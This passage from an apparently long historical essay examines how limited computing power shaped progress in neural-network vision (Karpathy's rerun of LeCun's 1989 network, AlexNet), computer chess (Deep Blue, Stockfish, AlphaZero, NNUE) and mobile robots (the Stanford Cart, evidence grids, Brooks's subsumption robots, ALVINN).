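Slow computers also made such ideas harder to find. Karpathy could try a change and see the result within minutes, and several of his attempts failed, including a miniature Transformer. Twenty experiments of three to twelve days each would have taken two to eight months on LeCun's workstation. After these gains, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that anyone in 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

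### AlexNet

Recognising digits is an easy problem, and in 2010 most computer vision specialists still did not use neural networks to recognise objects in photographs. That changed with a contest in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the winning program, a neural network now known as AlexNet. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as leopard or mite, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers that used hand-designed image features.

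AlexNet is a convolutional network like LeCun's from 1989, but it has eight layers of weights instead of four, and 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many. Krizhevsky trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each, using 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million images from the web, labelled by people recruited online. Earlier collections typically had tens of thousands of images. Nobody could have made ImageNet in 1990, because there was no web from which to collect the images or recruit people to label them.

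The 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured some of their techniques separately. In a smaller test, a network with ReLUs learned six times as fast as one with an older type of unit. Two technical changes to the layers lowered the error rate by 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points. A wider network on both cards had an error rate 1.2 points lower than a narrower network on one card. Dropout and random cropping of the photographs mattered more, because the network began to memorise its training images if either was left out. Without cropping, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

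Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky put half of it on each card and let the halves exchange data only in certain layers. The team believed it could improve its results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

### How much was compute, data or technique?

In Karpathy's rerun, modern techniques removed 50 of the 82 errors and extra data removed 28. Together they removed only 58 because their effects overlap. Shifting the images and applying dropout, like adding data, help a network that has few examples to learn from. Training on the extra data meant going through 50,000 digits 100 times, about 30 times as many training steps as in 1989, which would have taken LeCun's workstation three months. So for a small network on an easy task, technique contributed more than data, and a 1989 computer could have achieved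 most of the gains, though slowly.

The order is different for photographs. Without ReLUs, AlexNet might have needed a month of training instead of a week, which would have been inconvenient but feasible. Without GPUs, it would have needed most of a year, if GPUs gave the same 50-fold speedup as in Cireșan's work. Without ImageNet, it would have had too little data to learn from. Compute and data were therefore both indispensable. Dropout and cropping, or something equally effective, were also needed, because 1.2 million photographs are few for a network with 60 million weights. The techniques that were measured separately explain only a small part of the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up.

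Researchers also started using suitable machines soon after they became available. Nvidia made its graphics chips much easier to program for general calculations in 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. Cireșan's record followed in 2010 and AlexNet in 2012, so prejudice against neural networks can have delayed progress on photographs by a few years at most.

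## Computer chess: fast search against human knowledge

Chess programs were not limited to 1 MIPS. *AI's Sudden Boil* attributes this to the game's prestige, which led computer companies to offer their most powerful machines and researchers to build special chess hardware. In 1997 one of these machines beat the world champion by examining about 40 billion positions per move. McCarthy considered this poor science. Later experiments suggest that a desktop computer of that time could have played about as well with better software.

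### Searching the game tree

Nearly all chess programs follow a plan that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program tries each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, which might simply count the pieces on each side. It then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, taking the highest score among the possible moves when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

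Programmers measure search depth in half-moves, each a move by one player. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking d half-moves ahead means examining about 35^d final positions.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to an even game. It turns to move B and sees that the opponent's first reply captures its queen for nothing. It can drop B at once, because the other replies could only make B look worse. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, notes that human players have always reasoned this way. If the program always tries the best move first, the number of final positions falls from 35^d to about 2 × 35^(d/2):

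| Half-moves ahead | Without pruning | With ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 3.7 billion |

Alpha-beta pruning saves nothing if a chess program tries the worst moves first, so programmers put much effort into guessing which moves are good. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and with good guesses, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9. A computer a thousand times as fast can therefore look only about four half-moves further ahead.

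Searching to a fixed depth also causes blunders. The search may stop just after the program's queen takes a pawn and miss that the opponent can take the queen. Programs therefore continue along sequences of captures until the position is quiet. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this improved play as much as searching four half-moves deeper. Following captures usually multiplies the number of positions by two to four, while four more half-moves can multiply it by a thousand, so the technique helped as much as a computer several hundred times as fast.

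### Programs that chose moves as people do

According to the Computer History Museum, early researchers saw that their computers were much too slow to search every line, and Shannon suggested using chess knowledge to discard bad moves. In 1957 Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM wrote a program that considered only the seven most plausible moves in each position. Looking four half-moves ahead meant evaluating 7^4 = 2,401 final positions, which took about eight minutes. Considering every legal move to the same depth would have meant evaluating 1.5 million positions, which would have taken three and a half days at that speed. But ideal alpha-beta pruning would have needed only 2,449 of those positions to cover every legal move. Even with imperfect guesses about the best moves, alpha-beta pruning would have removed most of the need to discard moves on a 1957 computer.

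Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an electrical engineer, made the most ambitious attempt to write a program that imitated a master. He worked for decades on the program, called Pioneer, which was meant to consider only moves that served an attack on a particular target, but it never played a full game in competition.

David Wilkins, a doctoral student at Stanford, got further in the late 1970s by tackling a narrower problem. His program PARADISE used about 200 hand-written rules to recognise patterns, such as an exposed king, in sharp positions. It used these patterns to form a plan, then searched a few dozen or a few hundred positions to check it. It found one winning combination 19 half-moves deep. A search of all moves to that depth would have to examine more than 10^15 positions, even with ideal pruning. However, PARADISE could only solve positions in which there was something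 to win by force, which is not the case for most positions in a game.

A program that discards moves can lose a game through a single serious oversight. If it wrongly discards the only good move in 5% of positions, it has a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without such an error. In the 1970s David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University switched their program to examining every legal move, and it played better. Hsu calls all later chess machines clones, in one way or another, of the program's 1970s version, Chess 4.5.

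### From Belle to Deep Blue

The fastest machines had circuits that generated chess moves directly. Positions per second are approximate:

| Machine | Builders | Positions per second | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, early 1980s | Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, Bell Laboratories | 160,000 | First program to reach national master level |
| HiTech, mid-1980s | Hans Berliner's group, Carnegie Mellon | 175,000 | Won the Pennsylvania championship in 1987 |
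| Deep Thought, 1988 | Feng-hsiung Hsu and fellow students, Carnegie Mellon | 700,000 | Grandmaster-level results over 25 games |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, IBM | 200 million | Beat the world champion |

Berliner argued in his 1974 thesis that chess programs needed long-term strategy, but a decade later he was building one of the fastest search machines.

Some people expected the gains from speed to run out. Thompson had Belle play against copies of itself that searched to different depths. Searching an extra half-move ahead added about 250 rating points at first, but less once the program reached about 2,000 points, the level of a strong club player. According to a 1981 message by mclure, *John McCarthy and computer chess*, Thompson thought that the method might recently have hit a "brick wall". Hsu wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran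 a thousand times as fast, and Deep Blue was about that much faster. It looked about 12 half-moves ahead, compared with Belle's eight, as the arithmetic of pruning predicts. It also followed forcing lines, such as series of checks, to about 40 half-moves.

Deep Blue had 30 IBM processors and 480 special chips. The processors searched the first eight half-moves in software, and the chips finished the search. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, so by that estimate an ordinary computer would need to run at about 8 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to match it, at least ten thousand times the speed of a good desktop computer in 1997.

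Hsu nevertheless put chess knowledge ahead of speed when he designed the chip. In 1984 the program Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, lost 4–0 to David Levy, a player of similar strength who exploited its weaknesses. In 1996 Deep Blue was level with the world champion, Garry Kasparov, after four games, but Kasparov then found its weak points and won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu and his colleagues could have made the software two to four times as fast, but they used the time to add chess knowledge. The chip scored features such as pawn structure, trapped pieces and the safety of the king. Before a player castled, it calculated how safe the king would be on each side of the board and in the centre, and combined the three scores. The team adjusted the weights of these features between games.

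A hardware fault in early 1997 tested this knowledge by slowing a single chip to 7% to 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. The chip won all ten games against two leading programs. Better evaluation seems the most likely reason, although ten games are few and Hsu warned that such results are weak evidence of strength against people. But the knowledge also depended on the hardware. The same evaluation would have taken a personal computer 40,000 instructions per position, limiting it to fewer than 10,000 positions a second, while even the faulty chip examined well over 100,000.

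On 11 May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ to 2½. In *Deep Blue* (2001), its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, credited several factors, including the chip, parallel processing, the deeper search of forcing lines and the evaluation function. The result surprised some AI researchers. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), McDermott admitted that only a year earlier he had told students that computers were many years from challenging the best players. McCarthy made a much better forecast in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), where he thought that known methods and faster hardware, probably with special chess chips, could plausibly beat the champion within ten years.

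### McCarthy's complaint

McCarthy objected to how the machines won. Researchers had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and cheaply. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

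McCarthy named three human abilities that chess programs lacked. People pick out a few promising moves and ignore the rest. They also remember why a move failed and reject it in similar positions, whereas programs refuted the same moves millions of times. Finally, people divide the board into parts, analyse each one and then consider how the parts interact. He thought people would play chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs would not be able to search it deeply.

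*The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) uses an endgame from Berliner's thesis as an example. Only the kings and one pawn can move in it. A person sees that White's king can walk around the blocked pawns and capture one from behind, while Black's king has to stay near White's free pawn. Berliner had expected programs that looked five half-moves ahead to miss the plan. In 1989 McCarthy asked participants in the computer world championship to try the position, and all their programs solved it by searching for three to twenty seconds. A person would find the problem no harder if White's king started further away, although the win would take more moves.

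The historian Nathan Ensmenger agrees with much of this criticism. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), he argues that tournament chess distracted researchers from more general and theoretically productive work. But Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote chess programs himself, told the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* that chess had made several important contributions to AI, including showing how far simple brute-force search could go. Most researchers of the 1950s had not expected it to go so far. The strongest evidence for McCarthy's side came later, from programs that needed far less searching.

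McCarthy had predicted such programs in 1989, when he wrote that "factors of thousands and even millions in search efficiency await us". To encourage more efficient programs, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical personal computers.

### New programs on old computers

By the 2010s chess programs on ordinary computers were much stronger than any human, and Kasparov has written that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue. Phones are much faster than the desktops of 1997, so this comparison alone does not show how much the software improved. Hippke tried to separate the effects of hardware and software in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

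The first, Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), tested Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 with a hand-coded evaluation function. Hippke estimated how well it would play on older processors by having slower copies play faster ones on a modern computer, then matching the number of positions they examined to the older processors' speeds. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would reach 2,850 points, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, which went on sale in 1994.

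A year later, Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the work with a more direct measure of speed. Hippke started from a published rating for Stockfish 8 on a known computer and halved its thinking time again and again. Some of the results were:

| Positions examined per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 |
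| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

According to the new estimate, a home computer from 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level with better software. Home computers actually reached that level around 2006, so better software would have saved about ten years.

Hippke estimated the error in the first estimate at less than 50%, which was too optimistic, since a different way of measuring speed moved the date by three years. The second post gives the possible error as "a factor of a few". Its benchmarks suggest that 1997 may be too late. Stockfish 8 needs about 80,000 positions per move, by interpolation, to reach a rating of 2,850. A 1995 Pentium ran it at 6,200 positions a second, so it would have needed about 13 seconds per move, well within the three minutes or so that championship games allow. Memory would probably not have been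 an obstacle, because a record of 80,000 positions takes only a megabyte or two.

The ratings are less certain because they come from fairly quick games between programs. A program that beats other programs may do less well against a champion who has time to look for its weaknesses, as Levy did. Human ratings, though, seem comparable across the decades. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth found them stable since the 1970s.

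Deep Blue examined about 500,000 times as many positions per move as Stockfish 8 needs for a similar rating, and the difference would still be large even if this estimate were far off. The ratio is well within the range McCarthy predicted. Stockfish needs fewer positions largely because it discards moves that look unpromising or searches them less deeply. So the first of McCarthy's three human abilities returned to chess programs, but programmers found the rules for it by trying thousands of changes and keeping those that won more games, not by studying how people think.

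### Old programs on new computers

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, also asked for the opposite experiment. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he pointed out that programmers design each program for the computers of its time. A new program may do well on a new machine partly because its methods only help there. Comparing programs only on new hardware would therefore exaggerate how much the new ones could have helped on old hardware.

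In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. It was rated 2,415 on a 90-MHz Pentium, and the match results implied a rating of about 2,689 on the server, compared with 3,630 for Stockfish. The faster computer therefore accounted for 274 points of the total 1,215-point gain, or 23%, and the software accounted for the rest.

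The split between hardware and software depends on the period, because each doubling of speed adds less than the one before. In Stockfish 8's ratings table, going from 8.7 to 17.5 million positions adds only 14 points. Hippke attributed 30% to 50% of the improvement between a 2013 version of Stockfish and a 2021 version to computing. The software's advantage also depends on the machine. Stockfish 8 could apparently have won the 1995 computer championship with about 1/50 of the winner's computing. With modern amounts of computing, Stockfish 13 matched Rebel while examining about 1/800 as many positions. The comparison is rough because the programs differ, but it supports Christiano's point.

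If these estimates are roughly right, the computers of the mid-1990s were fast enough for champion-level chess, but programmers lacked the software. IBM's special chips compensated for methods that nobody had yet found. Finding Stockfish's methods also took computing power, so a programmer in 1995 could not necessarily have written it.

Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing thousands of fast games between the old and new versions. Most useful changes add only a few rating points. Detecting a five-point gain with reasonable confidence takes about 20,000 games, or two weeks on one computer at a minute per game. At that rate, a developer could test about 26 changes a year, and several thousand would take more than a century. IBM could have shortened this to a few months by buying hundreds of personal computers. But at a minute per game, a 1995 computer would have examined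 only a few thousand positions per move, and changes that help such a shallow search do not always help a deeper one.

### Programs that learn to evaluate positions

Researchers also tried to replace the hand-written evaluation function with one that the program learned. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon through more than a million games against itself, and it played almost as well as the best humans. Sebastian Thrun tried a similar approach in chess with NeuroChess in 1995, but it lost most of its games against GNU Chess, an ordinary free program. Chess is harder for such a network because moving one piece by one square can change who is winning. A network was also much slower to calculate than a hand-written function, so the program could not search as deeply.

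AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, overcame both difficulties with far more computing. It was given only the rules and learned by playing 44 million games against itself. It beat Stockfish 8 while examining about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as its opponent. An estimate based on the size of its network puts its training at roughly 10^22 FLOP, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 1997 about 300 years.

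Such a network needs much less computing to run than to train. Hippke estimated that Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-MHz Pentium, if the machine could hold the network. Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing for the same rating. So a personal computer of the 1990s could perhaps have used the network, although no computer of that time could have trained it.

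In 2018, Yu Nasu designed NNUE, a kind of network that needs less computation, for computer shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish adopted it in 2020. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program updates the first layer of the network instead of recalculating it. According to SPEC's description of its processor benchmark *706.stockfish_r*, the network also uses low-precision whole-number arithmetic and lets Stockfish search millions of positions a second on ordinary processors.

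Training a network like this might have been possible in 1997. Suppose it takes a billion example positions, and an existing program scores each one by searching 10,000 others. A good desktop of 1997 searched about 50,000 positions a second, so it would need around six years to produce the scores. Ten such computers would need less than eight months, and Deep Blue could search that many positions in 14 hours. Training the network with ten passes through the examples would take about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or eight months on one desktop. The first NNUE network in Stockfish took up about 20 megabytes, which would have fitted in the memory of a well-equipped machine.

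These figures are rough, and they assume that someone already knew the right design. Nasu had seen AlphaZero succeed and could test versions of his network quickly, while a programmer in 1997 had reason to think that networks were too slow for chess. Hardware limits ruled out learning from scratch as AlphaZero did, and they made the approach that needed less computation hard to discover, but they do not seem to have ruled out learned evaluation altogether.

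Learned evaluation has also come closer to the human ability that McCarthy most wanted to understand. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Transformer on Stockfish's scores for positions from 10 million games. The model played fast online games at grandmaster strength without looking ahead. It has thus learned which moves deserve attention, but that knowledge is spread over 270 million weights, and nobody can yet write it out as the kind of explanation McCarthy wanted.

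## Mobile robots: designing for very small computers

Chess programmers could borrow some of the world's fastest computers, and tournament rules gave their programs minutes to choose a move. A mobile robot has to react before it hits something. It also has to either carry its computer, which limits the computer's size and power supply, or send its sensor readings by radio to a larger one. Around 1980, even the larger computers were much too slow to interpret camera images as fast as they arrived.

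Robot builders dealt with the shortage of computing power in different ways. Hans Moravec let his robot stand still for minutes at a time while a program built a model of the surroundings. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that didn't use such a model. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon trained a small neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands.

### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart was a vehicle about a metre square that sent television pictures to a DEC KL-10 computer. Moravec (1983), in *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover*, describes how it moved:

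1. The camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures.
2. The program picked about 30 distinctive points in the middle picture, such as the corners of objects, and looked for the same points in the other eight.
3. Near points shift more from picture to picture than distant ones, which gave the program the distance of each point. It made this calculation for all 36 pairs of pictures and kept the distance on which most pairs agreed.
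4. The program treated each point as an obstacle, larger if its position was uncertain, and planned a short path that kept well clear of them all.
5. The Cart drove about 75 centimetres and stopped. The program found the old points in new pictures, worked out how far the Cart had really moved, and planned again.

Each move took 10 to 15 minutes, so a 20-metre obstacle course took about five hours. Roughly a third of that time went on getting usable pictures, because the video equipment was so poor that the program combined 30 raw images into each good one. Computing took the rest. *Stanford Cart*, an online history of the vehicle, puts the KL-10's speed at about 2.5 MIPS, higher than Moravec's rating of 1.5. At 2.5 MIPS, a computer executes 1.5 billion instructions in ten minutes, so a robot would have needed about 1,500 MIPS to do the same work in one second.

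Moravec recorded three full runs. The two indoors went almost perfectly, although he had to end one early because the battery was low and other people were using the computer. Outdoors, the program ran so slowly that shadows shifted by up to half a metre between the Cart's moves, and it had used their sharp edges as landmarks. It lost track of the Cart's position, recorded the same obstacles in two places and treated a clear path as blocked. After a restart, the Cart ran into a large cardboard shape. The finished program never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed plain white cardboard objects about half the time.

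Slow hardware caused the trouble with shadows, but Moravec traced most of the other failures to the program. Before every collision, it had measured a few points on the obstacle, then discarded them because it couldn't find them again after the next move. The program also didn't use its prediction of how far the Cart would go when checking which points to trust. When he corrected this second fault and reran the program on the stored pictures from the outdoor run, nearly all the position errors disappeared. The same computer could have done better, but because runs took five hours and he had little time for testing, he had few chances to find such mistakes.

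### Evidence grids

At Carnegie Mellon, Moravec began to use a cheap sonar sensor that Polaroid had developed to focus cameras. It measured distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse, so it needed no image analysis. However, its beam was 30 degrees wide, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*. An echo from three metres away could come from anywhere on an arc about 1.6 metres long, so the reading was useless to a program that needed exact points.

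Moravec and Elfes (1985), in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, mapped places instead of objects by dividing the floor into a grid and keeping an estimate of whether each cell was occupied. An echo from three metres away is evidence that the nearer part of the beam is empty, and weaker evidence that any particular cell on the arc at that distance is occupied. Readings from other positions show that most of the arc is empty too, which narrows down where the object can be.

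In the version that students now learn, for example in a robotics course at the University of Washington, the program applies Bayes' theorem to each cell separately:

new odds that the cell is occupied = old odds × (probability of this reading if the cell is occupied / probability if it is empty)

Suppose the odds that a cell is occupied start at 1 to 1, and three readings are each twice as likely if it is occupied. The odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If a stray echo then gives a reading that is four times as likely if the cell is empty, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. One bad reading therefore makes the map less reliable but doesn't ruin it, whereas the Cart could hit an obstacle because its program had dropped a few points.

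Moravec's *2D sonar occupancy grid* (1998) describes a robot that, in 1990, took 624 sonar readings along an eight-metre hallway. The smooth walls deflected the sound, so more than half the distances were too long or missing. The program still produced a good map of 64 by 32 cells, because a learning process had adjusted how it interpreted readings in such places. By then a 20-MIPS computer could map and navigate in real time with a failure about every 1,000 metres, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)*, whereas the Cart had blundered every few tens of metres.

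Faster hardware accounts for only part of this improvement. Even with faster video equipment, a 20-MIPS computer would have cut the Cart's five-hour course only to about 38 minutes. The rest of the gain came from a sensor that needed far less computing and from a two-dimensional map. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) recalled that three-dimensional grids seemed out of reach until 1992, when his group found ways to cut the computation they required a hundredfold. Even then, the program needed 1,000 MIPS to process about one camera view per second.

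### Brooks's layers

Brooks thought that robots should not build such models at all. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that reads its sensors often enough has little need for a stored description of the room.

He called his design the subsumption architecture. The programmer builds it in layers, testing each one on the robot before adding the next. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The programmer does not rewrite the older layers, but a new layer can block or replace messages within them.

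Genghis was a six-legged robot 35 centimetres long. Each leg had one motor that swung it forwards and backwards and another that lifted it. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes its program as 57 small state machines that run at the same time. Each stores a few numbers, has a timer, and sends simple messages to others.

- **Standing:** Two machines per leg hold its motors in position.
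- **Walking:** One machine lowers any leg that is up, and another swings a raised leg forwards. A single machine adds up the positions of all six legs and, if the total is too far forward, tells them all to move back a little. Raised legs ignore this message, so the legs on the ground push the robot forwards. Another machine lifts the legs in turn, for example three at a time every 1.2 seconds.
- **Rough ground:** If a leg meets too much resistance on its way down, a further machine raises it slightly. When Genghis climbed over a five-centimetre obstacle, this reduced the variation in its forward and backward tilt by about a third.
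- **Following people:** Infrared sensors detect body heat. One machine keeps Genghis still until something warm moves nearby, and another shortens the backward swing of the legs on one side, which turns the robot towards the person.

No part of the program calculates where Genghis is or what the ground looks like. All of it ran on four 8-bit processors with about 11 kilobytes of memory, roughly a hundredth of what a PDP-10 program could address. Most of Brooks's other robots used similarly modest hardware:

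| Robot | Computer | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | A Lisp machine elsewhere in the laboratory | Avoids people and furniture, wanders, heads for distant places |
| Tom and Jerry, two toy cars | One chip with 256 logic gates in each | Avoid obstacles and follow moving objects |
| Herbert | 24 slow 8-bit processors | Takes empty drink cans from desks |
| Squirt | One 8-bit processor running 1,300 bytes of code | Hides in the dark and moves towards past noises |

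Herbert picked up cans more than a hundred times, but Brooks reports only one demonstration in which it found a can, took it and brought it back. On average, its chips worked loose within 15 minutes.

### Computers and theories of thought

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, argued that AI researchers' theories of thought reflected the computers they happened to have. An ordinary computer has one fast processor connected by a narrow channel to a large, passive memory, while a brain has billions of slow units that all work at once. Brooks thought the usual AI theory, in which a central reasoner looks up facts and searches through possible plans, owed more to the computer than to the brain. Constraints of the early machines, he argued, had "mistakenly become enshrined as principles" that outlived those machines.

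His evidence was mostly historical. In the 1940s Alan Turing considered giving a thinking machine eyes and ears, but for practical reasons he recommended games and code-breaking, which need little contact with the outside world. Lisp later made it easy to program searches and networks of linked symbols, and both became standard. Time-sharing then let researchers work all day on purely symbolic programs, but connecting a program to a robot slowed the work at least tenfold, and probably a hundredfold. Many researchers therefore studied imaginary worlds of toy blocks.

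Brooks also compared AI with cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In the 1940s and 1950s, cybernetics researchers worked with analogue devices that represent quantities as voltages. Their theories used feedback and smoothly changing quantities, and hardly any search. This comparison is better evidence than the history of AI alone because the two fields used different hardware, but Brooks admitted that he could not separate cause from effect even here.

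The argument about time-sharing is the most convincing, since a tenfold delay is enough reason to avoid robots. The design of the processor probably mattered less than Brooks suggested. Hidden Markov models and neural networks ran on the same ordinary computers, so the hardware made symbolic reasoning convenient but didn't rule out other approaches.

Moravec's record also conflicts with Brooks's claim that faster computers had hidden the weakness of search by letting researchers search further each year, and that a long freeze in computing power would have exposed it. The claim fits chess well, but by Moravec's figures, the computing power available to most AI programs had not grown in the previous thirty years.

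### Science or economy?

Brooks listed the ways technology had shaped his work. He had decided early that his robots should carry all their computing hardware, and battery power limited how much they could carry. His student Jon Connell found that mobile robots had about one watt available for computing per pound of weight. Brooks also wanted programs he could turn directly into chips, for robots so small that a colony of them could stay on a television screen and keep it clean.

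Small processors do not explain where the design came from, though. Allen, the first of the robots, ran on a Lisp machine, one of the better computers available to an individual AI researcher. Brooks also claimed much more than he needed to justify designing for small computers. He held that a complete model of a realistic environment was impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action, and that his approach could eventually account for human intelligence.

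So the design was both an adaptation to small computers and a scientific claim, and Brooks's robots supported the adaptation much better than the claim. Genghis showed that a robot with almost no computing power can walk over rough ground without a model, but it could not show that a robot with a thousand times the computing power would gain nothing from one. Brooks said that Allen outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors, but he gave no figures.

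Brooks's laboratory soon returned to using maps. Maja Matarić's robot Toto recognised walls and corridors, assigned a small group of finite-state machines to each landmark, and found its way back by passing messages between them. Brooks presented Toto as proof that a map need not be a central store of data. Toto also suggests that a robot does better with a map when it has to reach a particular place.

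### ALVINN

Brooks found support for his views in DARPA's programme to build a self-driving vehicle. The first driving software tried to construct a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and produced absurd results. Under pressure to show a moving vehicle, two teams gave up the model and wrote software that found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it. One of the teams was at Carnegie Mellon, where Pomerleau trained a neural network to drive the team's van, the Navlab.

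*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a network with 1,217 inputs: a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, an 8-by-32 laser range image, and one number for whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 outputs, 45 of them for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network therefore had about 37,000 weights.

Backpropagation trained the network in 40 passes through 1,200 artificial road images. This took about half an hour on the Warp, a parallel supercomputer that fitted in the van. The trained network then ran on an ordinary Sun workstation on board. It steered the Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny weather. A hand-written program did about as well at twice the speed, but it used the Warp, and comparable programs had taken many months to develop.

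A Sun-4 needed about six hours to generate the artificial images, and if their roads curved less than the real one, the network failed on sharp bends. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained a new version on real images while a person drove. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road and never demonstrates how to get back to it. Pomerleau's program therefore made 14 extra copies of each image, shifted sideways by up to 1.75 metres in each direction, and calculated the steering that would correct each error. It also kept a varied store of 200 examples, so that a long straight stretch would not train the network to ignore bends.

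The new network had only five hidden units and about 5,000 weights. After about five minutes of training on a Sun-4, it could follow a road at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and they drove for up to half a mile. In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns had reached 60 miles per hour on the motorway with special hardware and a hand-written program that tracked painted lines, but the program worked only on motorways.

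Better use of data made ALVINN faster to train. By the figures in the two papers, training the 1991 version took about a thirty-fifth as much arithmetic as training the earlier one. If the Sun-4 ran at 10 MIPS, a 1-MIPS computer could have trained the network in under an hour and steered the vehicle at walking pace. Researchers in 1980 thus had enough computing power for a simple learned driver, but backpropagation was not yet widely known. Based on the Navlab's long trips in the 1990s, Moravec estimated that driving reliably on many kinds of road took 100 MIPS.

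### Vacuum cleaners and maps

Brooks's approach succeeded commercially in vacuum cleaning, where mistakes do little harm. In 1990 he founded iRobot with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had helped to build Genghis. Its first Roomba vacuum cleaner, released in 2002, had no map. It moved in spirals, followed walls and changed direction when it bumped into something. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019) reports that Roombas were in millions of homes. In 2000, Moravec had forecast that robot vacuum cleaners would create a mass market, but he expected them to learn their way around the house first.

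A Roomba that misses a patch of carpet will probably cross it later, but factory robots had to be more reliable. According to Moravec, customers rejected robots that got lost after a month of perfect work, and would accept a fault about every six months. The 10-MIPS computers in commercial robots could track only a few landmarks on each stretch of a route, and a specialist had to choose those landmarks by hand. Only about ten thousand mobile robots were working worldwide in 2000.

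Mapping eventually became standard in homes and factories. *Robot Evidence Grids* (Martin and Moravec, 1996) describes how researchers extended the grids from sonar to stereo cameras and other sensors. The basic method assumes that the robot knows where it is, so others developed ways to estimate the map and the robot's position together. Many vacuum cleaners, including later Roombas, now map the home. Moravec helped found Seegrid, which makes warehouse vehicles that navigate by camera. In 2004 he put their onboard computing power at about a billion operations per second, not far below what the Cart would have needed to work in real time.

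### Learned control with large models

Later systems used ALVINN's method on a much larger scale. In 2016 engineers at Nvidia trained a convolutional network on about 72 hours of human driving and, like Pomerleau, used shifted images to teach it to recover from errors. Since 2024 Tesla's driver-assistance software has relied on neural networks from camera images to steering and braking. Waymo's driverless taxis combine large learned models with laser rangefinders and detailed maps made in advance, so they draw on both Pomerleau's and Moravec's approaches.

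Many developers of robots with arms now start with a network trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such recordings for its 2024 model π0, which has 3.3 billion weights, more than 600,000 times as many as the 1991 version of ALVINN. In February 2025, Figure introduced Helix, which uses two networks to control its humanoid robots. A network with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the spoken request seven to nine times a second, and one with 80 million weights controls the arms and hands 200 times a second.

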